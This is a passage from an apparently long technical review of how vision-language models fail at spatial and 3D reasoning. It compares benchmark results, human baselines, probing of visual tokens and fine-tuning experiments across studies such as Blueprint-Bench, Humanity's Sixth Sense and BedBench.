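The first row makes the help look more effective than it was. Cao and colleagues chose the questions partly by whether the model had originally answered them correctly, taking 24 it got right and 76 it got wrong, and reused those answers as the baseline. If the model's answers vary between runs, a second attempt with the same prompt would probably have scored higher than 24%. Comparing the later rows with each other avoids this problem.

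Describing the room first had helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B a lot with its quarters, but here it made no clear difference to the model's choices, though six more answers came with a valid explanation. The pictures stayed in the prompt, and keeping them there had also weakened the effect in the earlier experiment. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra found only 3 of the 20 moved objects in the reconstruction condition, where it used software to build a rough 3D model of the room. That condition also changed the tools and instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

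True camera data helped far more. It gives the position, direction and lens of the camera for each view, so a model can work out where an unmoved object should appear. With this data, the model found 14 of the 20 moved objects, up from 4 with the advice alone, and explained all 14 correctly. It could evidently make the comparison once it knew where the cameras were. For moved objects, the result counts against the computation explanation and suggests that the model hadn't recovered the camera positions from the pictures, or hadn't used them.

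The model still missed 11 of the 18 turned objects. Camera data doesn't include which way a chair faces, so the model has to read that from the chair's surfaces in each view. GPT-5 had the same trouble in SpinBench, where it could identify which way an object slid but not which way it turned. These errors most likely come from extraction, although the model might instead identify each orientation correctly and fail to relate them across views.

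Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 questions and tested it on 201 questions about other rooms. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when the training examples gave only the answer, and to 41.8% when they also explained what had changed and which views showed the change. The encoder and connector stayed frozen, and every question has the same wording, so the model can't have learned to answer from the text. The gains are therefore fairly good evidence that the visual tokens already contained information that the language model hadn't been using or hadn't been able to compare. SpaceCast-Bench reports larger gains from similar training, but its model may have learned to answer from the text.

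How much the model learned is less certain. A model that always chose the same letter could score 29.4% on this test set. One that learned only to rule out a distractor would get a third of such questions right, which is about what training on answers alone achieved. Training with explanations seems to have taught the model more, but the 8.5-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The difference comes from questions about turned objects, where accuracy went from 32.8% to 58.2%. Accuracy on moved objects stayed at 31.4%.

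The strictest check showed each question with its four pictures in four different orders. The model trained with explanations found the right view in all four orders for 11.9% of the questions, compared with 3.0% for the model trained on answers alone. If the first model had guessed independently each time at its average accuracy, it would have scored about 2%, so it had learned something about some of the rooms.

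## Comparisons with human performance

A model's low score means little if people would score low too. People mostly failed on SIRI-Bench's video problems as well, but they scored 87.2% on SpaceCast-Bench. The SpaceCast-Bench photographs and ordinary knowledge of rooms must be enough to answer most of its questions, so a model's errors there can't all be due to information missing from the photographs.

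A human score also depends on how researchers collected it. On SpatiaLab, people scored about 23 points lower without answer options. MindEdit-Bench reports the majority vote of three people, which raises the human score. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be right about 90% of the time. The 120 human answers for FlowBench's simulated rooms give a margin of error of about 9 points, which is more than the gap between people and GPT-6 Astra. People who have to answer quickly and without paper will also do worse than people who have plenty of time and can work on paper, and a model that writes thousands of words before it answers has something like that paper.

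### Tasks that take several looks

People examine a crowded picture piece by piece, and the time they take is a rough measure of how many steps they needed. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, used that time to predict where models would fail. They propose that VLMs can reason step by step in words but can't examine an image step by step. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks, and varied how much step-by-step work each one required:

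- In the odd-one-out task, five of six line drawings follow the same geometric rule and the sixth breaks it. The figures need between one and four basic elements to construct.
- In the counting task, a picture contains one to eight irregular shapes. They are either separate or overlap by 60–80%, and they either share one colour or have a different colour each.
- In the rotation task, two letters appear at different angles, and the question is whether they are the same or mirror images. The angle between them varies in steps of 10 degrees.

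Each person answered 50 questions, and at least ten people saw each picture. People took longer to answer when the figures were more complex, the shapes more numerous or the angles larger, and the models were less accurate on the same pictures. The correlation between human response time and model accuracy was −0.73 across the 37 geometric rules, −0.97 for counting and −0.88 for rotations of up to 90 degrees, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

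The table gives average accuracy. The first two model columns cover the four models above, and the last covers three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4).

| Task | People | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 78.2% | 66.9% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| Count separate shapes, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Count separate shapes, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
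| Count overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Count overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 72.1% |
| Same letter or mirror image | 79.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |

This account groups the tasks differently than the division between perception and inference does. Counting overlapping shapes is perception, since all of them are in the picture, and matching a rotated letter is inference, but models did badly on both. According to Budny and colleagues, both tasks require more than a single look. The same idea could explain why the models tested in StateSight did worse at counting groups of cells in plain view than at folding a cube. This account is closest to the access explanation, because Budny and colleagues cite earlier evidence that encoders preserve enough information for such tasks and that the language model fails to decode it.

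Giving overlapping shapes different colours helped the models much more than it helped people. Budny and colleagues suggest that a colour gives the model a name for each shape, such as "the red one", so that it can work through the shapes in text. Another explanation fits this result equally well. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the BabyVision researchers blame a "verbalization bottleneck" for models' failures on their test of visual tasks that young children can do. They think models lose whatever they can't put into words. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a task that takes one look but is hard to describe.

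A more basic problem with using response time as evidence is that people slow down for any kind of difficulty. In the odd-one-out task, human accuracy predicted model accuracy (a correlation of 0.75) about as well as human response time did, so the times may only show which rules are hard. Overlapping shapes of the same colour are also hard to see. Budny and colleagues write that people sustained their accuracy across the counting conditions, but human accuracy fell from 98.7% to 69.9% when shapes of one colour overlapped. The instructions had also asked for speed. If the edges between shapes are hard to extract, people will slow down and models will fail, whether or not the models have trouble with successive steps.

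Budny and colleagues tried to settle the matter by giving o3 tools for cropping and rotating images, on 400 of the harder questions. It then scored 88.8% on rotation, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for reasoning models without tools. It counted eight separate shapes perfectly but scored 10.0% on eight overlapping shapes of one colour, against 73.5% for people. They explain the low score by saying that cropping can't isolate overlapping shapes. That may be true, but it means that extra steps support the hypothesis when they help and don't count against it when they fail. The rotation result is ambiguous too, because the tool rotates the image for the model, which is what a model with a computation failure would need.

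The clearest evidence comes from the pictures of eight separate shapes of one colour, where each shape is easy to see but there are many to count. The four ordinary models got 58.5% right when they answered directly and 70.9% when they counted one at a time in words. Missing information in the encoder's output can't explain that gain, since the pictures were the same. So taking too few successive steps probably causes some errors in these 2024 and 2025 models, but the study doesn't show that it causes most of them.

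### A floor plan from twenty photographs

Combining photographs of an apartment into a floor plan also takes many looks. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and found that most models' plans were no better than plans drawn without photographs. Agents that could revise their drawings did no better than models that answered in one go. On the second version, which Andon Labs released in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 0.362. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score.

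The score mostly measures which rooms connect. Half of it is the number of room pairs joined by a door in both the drawn plan and the real one, divided by the number joined in either. Another 20% compares how many doors each room has, and the rest covers the overall density of connections (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and their orientation (5%). Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan gets 0. A mirror image of the correct plan loses no points, and room shapes and lengths in metres don't affect the score.

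The human score is reported to three decimal places but covers only 12 of the 50 apartments, so it is much less reliable than it looks. In the original study, apparently one person drew the plans from a folder of photographs, also for 12 apartments, and the second version may reuse those drawings. All of those plans showed the connections between rooms correctly. They lost points because the scoring program identifies rooms by size rank rather than type, and the person sometimes ranked the rooms wrongly.

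That penalty can be severe. Suppose the rooms, numbered from largest to smallest, are the living room, bedroom, kitchen and bathroom. Doors join the living room to the bedroom and the kitchen, and the bedroom to the bathroom, so the real connections are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. Someone who draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom produces 1–3, 1–2 and 3–4. Only two of the four distinct pairs match, so the plan scores 0.5 on the most important component. Petersson and colleagues suspected that a different scoring method would put people much further ahead. The second version has the same six components with the same weights, so the same penalty probably lowers its human score.

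Even so, the rise from near-random plans to 0.586 is hard to explain unless models got better at combining views. When the second version came out, all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms and differed mainly in whether they connected the rooms correctly. An agent that only recognised kitchens and bathrooms could count the rooms but would have to guess which ones were connected.

The agents may base some of those guesses on earlier apartments. Each agent keeps its notepad from one apartment to the next, and Andon Labs reports that the best models use it to record typical layouts. An agent that has noted that small bathrooms usually open off a hallway can place some doors without finding them in the photographs. Running the agents with their finished notepads but no photographs would show how much the notes contribute.

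The score also doesn't show how an agent arrives at a plan. The agent might build up a layout of the whole apartment, or it might match pairs of photographs by a shared feature, such as a blue door, and use a drawing program to work out the geometry. Matching pairs doesn't require information about the camera's position, which GPT-6 Astra Pro seemed to lack when it searched for moved objects in SSoN.

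### Questions that people find obvious

Models of the same generation do far worse against people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with the AI company Elorian. Its 522 open-ended questions are about things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the October 2026 paper, answered 53.6% correctly. On the 176 questions about physical and spatial logic, the scores were 94.9% and 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale AI's own leaderboard, Scale Labs, with 55.4%, but its lead is well within the margin of error.

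*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) includes spatial questions that sound easy but that models get wrong. One asks whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Another asks whether the "T" in a Wal-Mart sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes because the two line up in the picture, but the stop sign isn't directly below the letter in the actual scene.

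Twenty annotators supplied the human answers under the same open-ended conditions as the models. The published figures imply 486 correct answers out of 522, with one answer per question, so majority voting didn't raise the score. The choice of questions did raise it, because a question was kept only if reviewers in three successive rounds agreed on its answer, and 85% of the drafts failed. This filter removed questions that people disagree on, but not those that models disagree on, so some gap in people's favour was likely from the start. The reference answers also rest on reviewers' agreement rather than physical measurement.

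Questions that people find easy don't always produce a large gap between people and models, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects text and image questions that are straightforward for people, and the top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A human baseline with one answer per question can't show whether people are more consistent.

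GPT-6 Astra's score of 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* may include some correct guesses. The model scored only 6.6% without the pictures, but in that test it was instructed not to guess when it lacked information. Many questions have two possible answers, such as whether a diver can see a certain fish, so a model willing to guess would score higher without them, though the chance level is unknown.

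The paper also includes a newer test of the idea that models need more looks. On about three quarters of the questions, four models ran as agents that could crop, zoom and re-examine the material. Total failures fell from 944 to 759. Cases where the model had missed the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, as expected under the serial account. But cases where the model mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in space, as with the falling "T", barely changed, from 102 to 101. Another model assigned these causes from the written answers without seeing the pictures, so the exact counts are uncertain.

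People got nearly all the spatial questions right from the same flat images the agents were given, so the images must contain enough cues to depth, although the paper argues that zooming into a flat image can't recover lost depth. The agents either didn't extract those cues or didn't use them, and looking again didn't help.

### Why one test shows a tie and the other a wide gap

Of the models with scores on both tests, these three do best on each:

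| | Blueprint-Bench 2 | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.586 | 93.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 | 44.6% |

The two scales measure different things, so the similarity between the models' scores is a coincidence. The headline results differ mostly because the human scores differ. One human score comes from a dozen apartments and a scoring rule that deducts points for small errors about size, while the other comes from questions selected because people agree on the answers.

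The kind of spatial knowledge a task requires probably matters more than access to tools, since GPT-6 Astra reached only 59.3% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* even when it worked as an agent. An agent can get every connection between rooms in an apartment right without knowing any distance, while questions about whether something fits, is within reach or is hidden from view depend on size and depth. GPT-6 Astra scored between 22% and 26% on the 27 questions about reach at every reasoning setting tested, so longer reasoning didn't supply the missing distances. Scoring the agents' floor plans on room dimensions, and having several people draw all 50 apartments, would show whether the agents still tie with people.

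## BedBench: several methods applied to the same objects

Most of the studies so far used one method each, on their own pictures and models, so their results could conflict for many reasons. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, released in October 2026, allows a more direct comparison because it applied several methods to the objects in its benchmark, BedBench. It ran most of its tests of what causes the failures on one model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B.

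Each of the 100 main objects consists of 10 to 15 equal cubic blocks joined face to face. The model receives two pictures of the object, taken looking down from opposite sides. The blocks are grey in some tasks and come in up to 12 colours in others. The 13 tasks include counting the blocks, deciding whether the object would fit in a box of a given size, and picking out the false outline from three. The team tested 12 open-weight models and four proprietary ones (GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Thirty people aged 16 to 35 each answered one question per task, spending about a minute and a half on each.

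### Counting the blocks of every colour

The gap between people and models is widest when the task is to list every colour in an object and count the blocks of each colour. An answer is correct only if every count is right. The table compares people with the best model on seven of the tasks. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | People | Best model | Best fixed answer |
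|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks of every colour | 93.3% | 7.2% (Gemma4-31B) | 1.0% |
| Name the commonest colour or colours | 76.7% | 37.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 9.0% |
| Count all the blocks | 76.7% | 40.0% (Gemma4-E4B) | 34.0% |
| Count the different colours | 83.3% | 70.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 24.0% |
| Would the object fit in this box? | 73.3% | 91.6% (Gemma4-31B) | 50.0% |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 63.3% | 90.0% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) | 77.0% |
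| Is any of the object's outlines symmetrical? | 53.3% | 61.0% (Gemma4-26B-A4B) | 58.0% |

The best models beat people on two yes-or-no questions about geometry, the box and the column. The box result is more impressive because most of the correct answers to the column question are "no". Always answering "no" would score 77%, well above the human score and only 13 points below GLM-4.6V-Flash. The human scores are imprecise, since each is based on 30 answers. But for counting every colour, the 95% confidence interval for the human score is 79% to 98%, so the gap between people and models is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

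Requiring every count to be right understates how well the models count individual colours. An object has nearly eight colours on average, and Qwen3.5-27B counted 48% of those correctly even though it got the whole list right for only 3.0% of objects. That is still worse than answering "one" for every colour, which would get 61.5% of them right. People must be right about 99% of the time per colour to get the whole list right as often as they do, if their errors are independent.

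Models mostly counted too many blocks. Qwen3.5-27B's lists averaged 14.9 blocks, against a true average of 11.4. It may have counted some blocks twice because they appear in both pictures, though the team didn't test this. Asking about one colour at a time barely helped. Across the 12 open-weight models, accuracy on the colours present rose from 32.5% to 33.2%, and the models more often reported colours that weren't there. Answer length therefore can't be the main problem.

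### The same blocks as flat tiles

The team then drew each object's blocks as separate square tiles in one flat image, keeping the same colours and numbers. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Of its 238 wrong answers on the tiles, 187 were wrong only because it called one gold block yellow. If gold and yellow count as the same colour, it scored 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the 3D pictures.

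So the model can sort a dozen blocks by colour, count them and report the result in the required format. But in the tiles, no block hides another, there is no depth, and the model doesn't have to match blocks across two pictures. Combining views counts as spatial inference, so the tile result doesn't show whether Qwen3.5-27B failed to see the blocks or failed to match them.

### Reading the counts from the visual tokens

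To find out whether the information was lost before it reached the language model, the team trained a probe on the connector's output. The probe pooled each picture's 169 visual tokens using learned weights, then passed the result through a small neural network that produced 12 counts. After training on 800 other objects, it got every count right for 65.0% of the benchmark's objects, compared with 3.0% for the model itself. A probe of the same design scored 61.7% on the encoder's output, so the connector doesn't seem to lose the information. The corresponding probe on Gemma4-31B's encoder scored 44.7%, compared with 4.0% for the full model.

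An earlier round of probing, on its own, would have looked like good evidence for the extraction explanation. Those probes averaged all the tokens of a picture and trained on about 80 objects at a time, and none got the full list right for more than 3.5% of objects. With the better design, accuracy at the connector was 28.0% after 200 training objects, 49.7% after 400 and 65.0% after 800, and it was still rising.

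### Training only the language model

The team then fine-tuned only the language model in Qwen3.5-27B on the same 800 objects, keeping the encoder and connector frozen. The score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. As in SSoN, the wording never changes and no fixed answer scores more than 1%, so the fine-tuned model must be using the pictures. The encoder and connector must therefore have already been supplying much of the visual information it needed.

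Comparing models of different sizes supports the same conclusion. In the Qwen3.5 family, probes recovered the total number of blocks, colours and floors about as well from the smallest encoder as from larger ones. Yet the models' accuracy at counting the different colours rose from 6.0% with 0.8 billion parameters to 45.2% in Qwen3.5-27B. The larger models presumably make better use of information that the small ones already receive.

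### Asking for the commonest colours

A model that knows how many blocks of each colour there are should also know which colour is the commonest. The team put that question to the fine-tuned model in several ways:

| What the model received | Commonest colours correct |
|---|---|
| The two pictures | 35.0% |
| Its own colour counts, as text | 74.2% |
| The correct colour counts, as text | 99.0% |

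The model had no trouble finding the largest number in a list. With the pictures, it named the most common colours correctly only 40.8% of the time, even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly in a separate run. It could count the colours but didn't use the counts when the question changed, which fits the access explanation. But the model may instead have had too few steps to work out the answer. It had been trained to write out the counts one by one, whereas the new question required it to count every colour and compare the results before writing its first word. Letting it list the counts and then answer, with the pictures still in view, would help to separate the two explanations.

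Models that hadn't been fine-tuned were inconsistent too. When the 12 open-weight models counted all the blocks in an object, their answers matched the sum of their own colour counts 4.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. The direct answers were correct 31.8% of the time, and the sums 3.8%. These models don't estimate a total by adding up their colour counts, and they don't seem to use one internal inventory of the object for both questions.

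### Longer reasoning and misread pictures

The team also varied how many tokens Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B could spend on reasoning before they answered. These are the averages for the two models:

| Task | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Count all the blocks | 37.4% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
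| Pick out the false or true outline | 51.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

Reasoning helped with a task that is easy to put into words, since a model can list each colour it finds, but it nearly halved accuracy at counting all the blocks. In one case, both models gave the right total, 12, without reasoning. With reasoning and a 4,096-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B answered 9 and Gemma4-31B answered 14, after repeatedly revising how they fitted the two pictures together. The limit cut off many reasoning attempts, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. But unfinished reasoning can't fully explain the problem with colours, because the four proprietary models at high reasoning settings counted every colour correctly for only 1% to 6% of objects.

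The team read 65 reasoning traces from seven models and marked individual steps by hand. Of the 44 traces with a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture, such as a block in the wrong place or a gold block called yellow. Models usually kept reasoning from these mistakes instead of correcting them. Only 3 of the 44 contained a step marked as a correct reading, compared with 16 of the 21 traces with a right answer.

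Traces are doubtful evidence of how a model reached its answer, and for GPT-5 and the two Gemini models the team had only summaries of the reasoning. Some traces that led to correct answers also consisted mostly of misreadings and repetition, so a misreading in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer. Still, 42 out of 44 is a very high proportion, and the errors are easy to check against the known position of every block.

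### Answers that don't need the pictures

The team removed the pictures for three models to see which scores depended on them. Accuracy at counting every colour fell to zero, so guessing doesn't explain the few correct counts the models made with the pictures. Other scores stayed above zero. All three models answered that every object had three floors, which was right 43% of the time, and that no two neighbouring blocks shared a colour, which was right 51% of the time.

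On the question about tall columns, removing the pictures lowered Gemma4-31B's accuracy from 83.0% to 23% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 89.6% to 77%. The drops differ largely because of the answer each model gave without the pictures. Gemma4-31B always answered "yes", while Qwen3.5-27B always answered "no", which was correct more often. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that Gemma4-31B relies more on the pictures.

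The most extreme case was the multiple-choice control for counting all the blocks, in which the third of five totals is always correct. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the pictures by always choosing the third option, but 78.0% with them. Qwen3.5-27B scored 39.8% on the open question and 91.8% on this version with the same pictures. A researcher who saw only the higher score might conclude that the model could count blocks.

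### How both results can be true

The traces appear to show perception failures, but the probe shows that information about the blocks reached the language model. These results are compatible because a misreading in a trace need not come from the encoder. To write that the back row has three blocks, the language model must find the relevant visual tokens and put their contents into words. If that step goes wrong, the sentence is false even though the tokens were good enough, and the rest of the reasoning then uses it as input. Someone reading only the trace therefore can't distinguish an access failure from an encoder failure.

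For example, Qwen3.5-27B often called gold blocks yellow, and 66 of the 100 objects contain at least one gold block. The probe got 65 objects completely right on average, so at least 31 of those must have contained gold. The tokens therefore probably contain information that separates gold from yellow, and the language model doesn't fully use it. Similarly, *SpaceCast-Bench* concludes that recovering 3D structure from images is a primary bottleneck, but that recovery could fail inside the language model.

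*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows one way this can happen after the information arrives. It tested models on pictures altered so that the number of something differs from the familiar one. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the familiar number, probes had found the true number with over 50% probability in a middle layer in 62.5% of cases, before the familiar one took over in later layers. BedBench's objects are random and have no familiar number of blocks, so this mechanism may not apply to them. The BedBench team didn't probe the language model's layers, and says that its results don't show where in that model the failure occurs.

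The trained probe also leaves open what exactly arrives. It is a small neural network that practised on 800 objects with the correct answers, so it may have learned to count blocks instead of reading off a count that was already there. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this division of labour explicit for black stones on a board. Its probe decides for each token whether a stone is present, and a separate sum then gives the total:

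N_H = Σ f(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th visual token and f(zᵢ) is 1 if the probe finds a stone there and 0 if it doesn't. If N_H equals the true number, the encoder has kept every stone, but the addition took place outside the model. Another of BedBench's probes similarly estimates from each token how much to add to each colour's count, sums the results over both pictures, and gets 77.0% of the objects completely right from the encoder's output.

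A simpler probe would be less able to do the calculation itself. *RepProbe* (2026), which asks models to count repeated actions in videos, used a linear probe on the final layer's output, the same numbers that the model turns into its answer. The model's output step is also linear, so the probe can't do any calculation that this step couldn't. The probe still recovered the count far more accurately than the model reported it. This is stronger evidence that a count is present than BedBench's probe provides, though for a different task.

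If BedBench's probe did learn to count, the computation explanation remains possible. The tokens may clearly show the visible faces in each picture, while the language model can't match them across the two views before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result doesn't show which explanation is right, because training on the same 800 objects could have taught the language model either to match the views or to use information it had been ignoring. The probe's 65.0% and the fine-tuned model's 68.6% are therefore less independent than they seem.

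The probe and the fine-tuned model may also have learned a regularity in the colours. BedBench colours neighbouring blocks in fixed pairs, such as green with gold and cyan with yellow, to make the edges between them harder to see. An object with two green blocks will therefore tend to have about two gold ones. This would help a trained system tell gold from yellow or guess the number of blocks it can't see well. Testing both systems on objects with randomly chosen colours would show how much this matters.

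The evidence that the encoder keeps information the model fails to use is also limited to colour counts. When probes had to work out how many blocks two objects have in common, they got no more than 4.4% of answers completely right, and they had little success in judging whether an outline is symmetrical. These were the same small probes on averaged tokens that had failed at colour counts, and the team didn't repeat the tests with more training objects. For these two tasks, the encoder may have lost the information.
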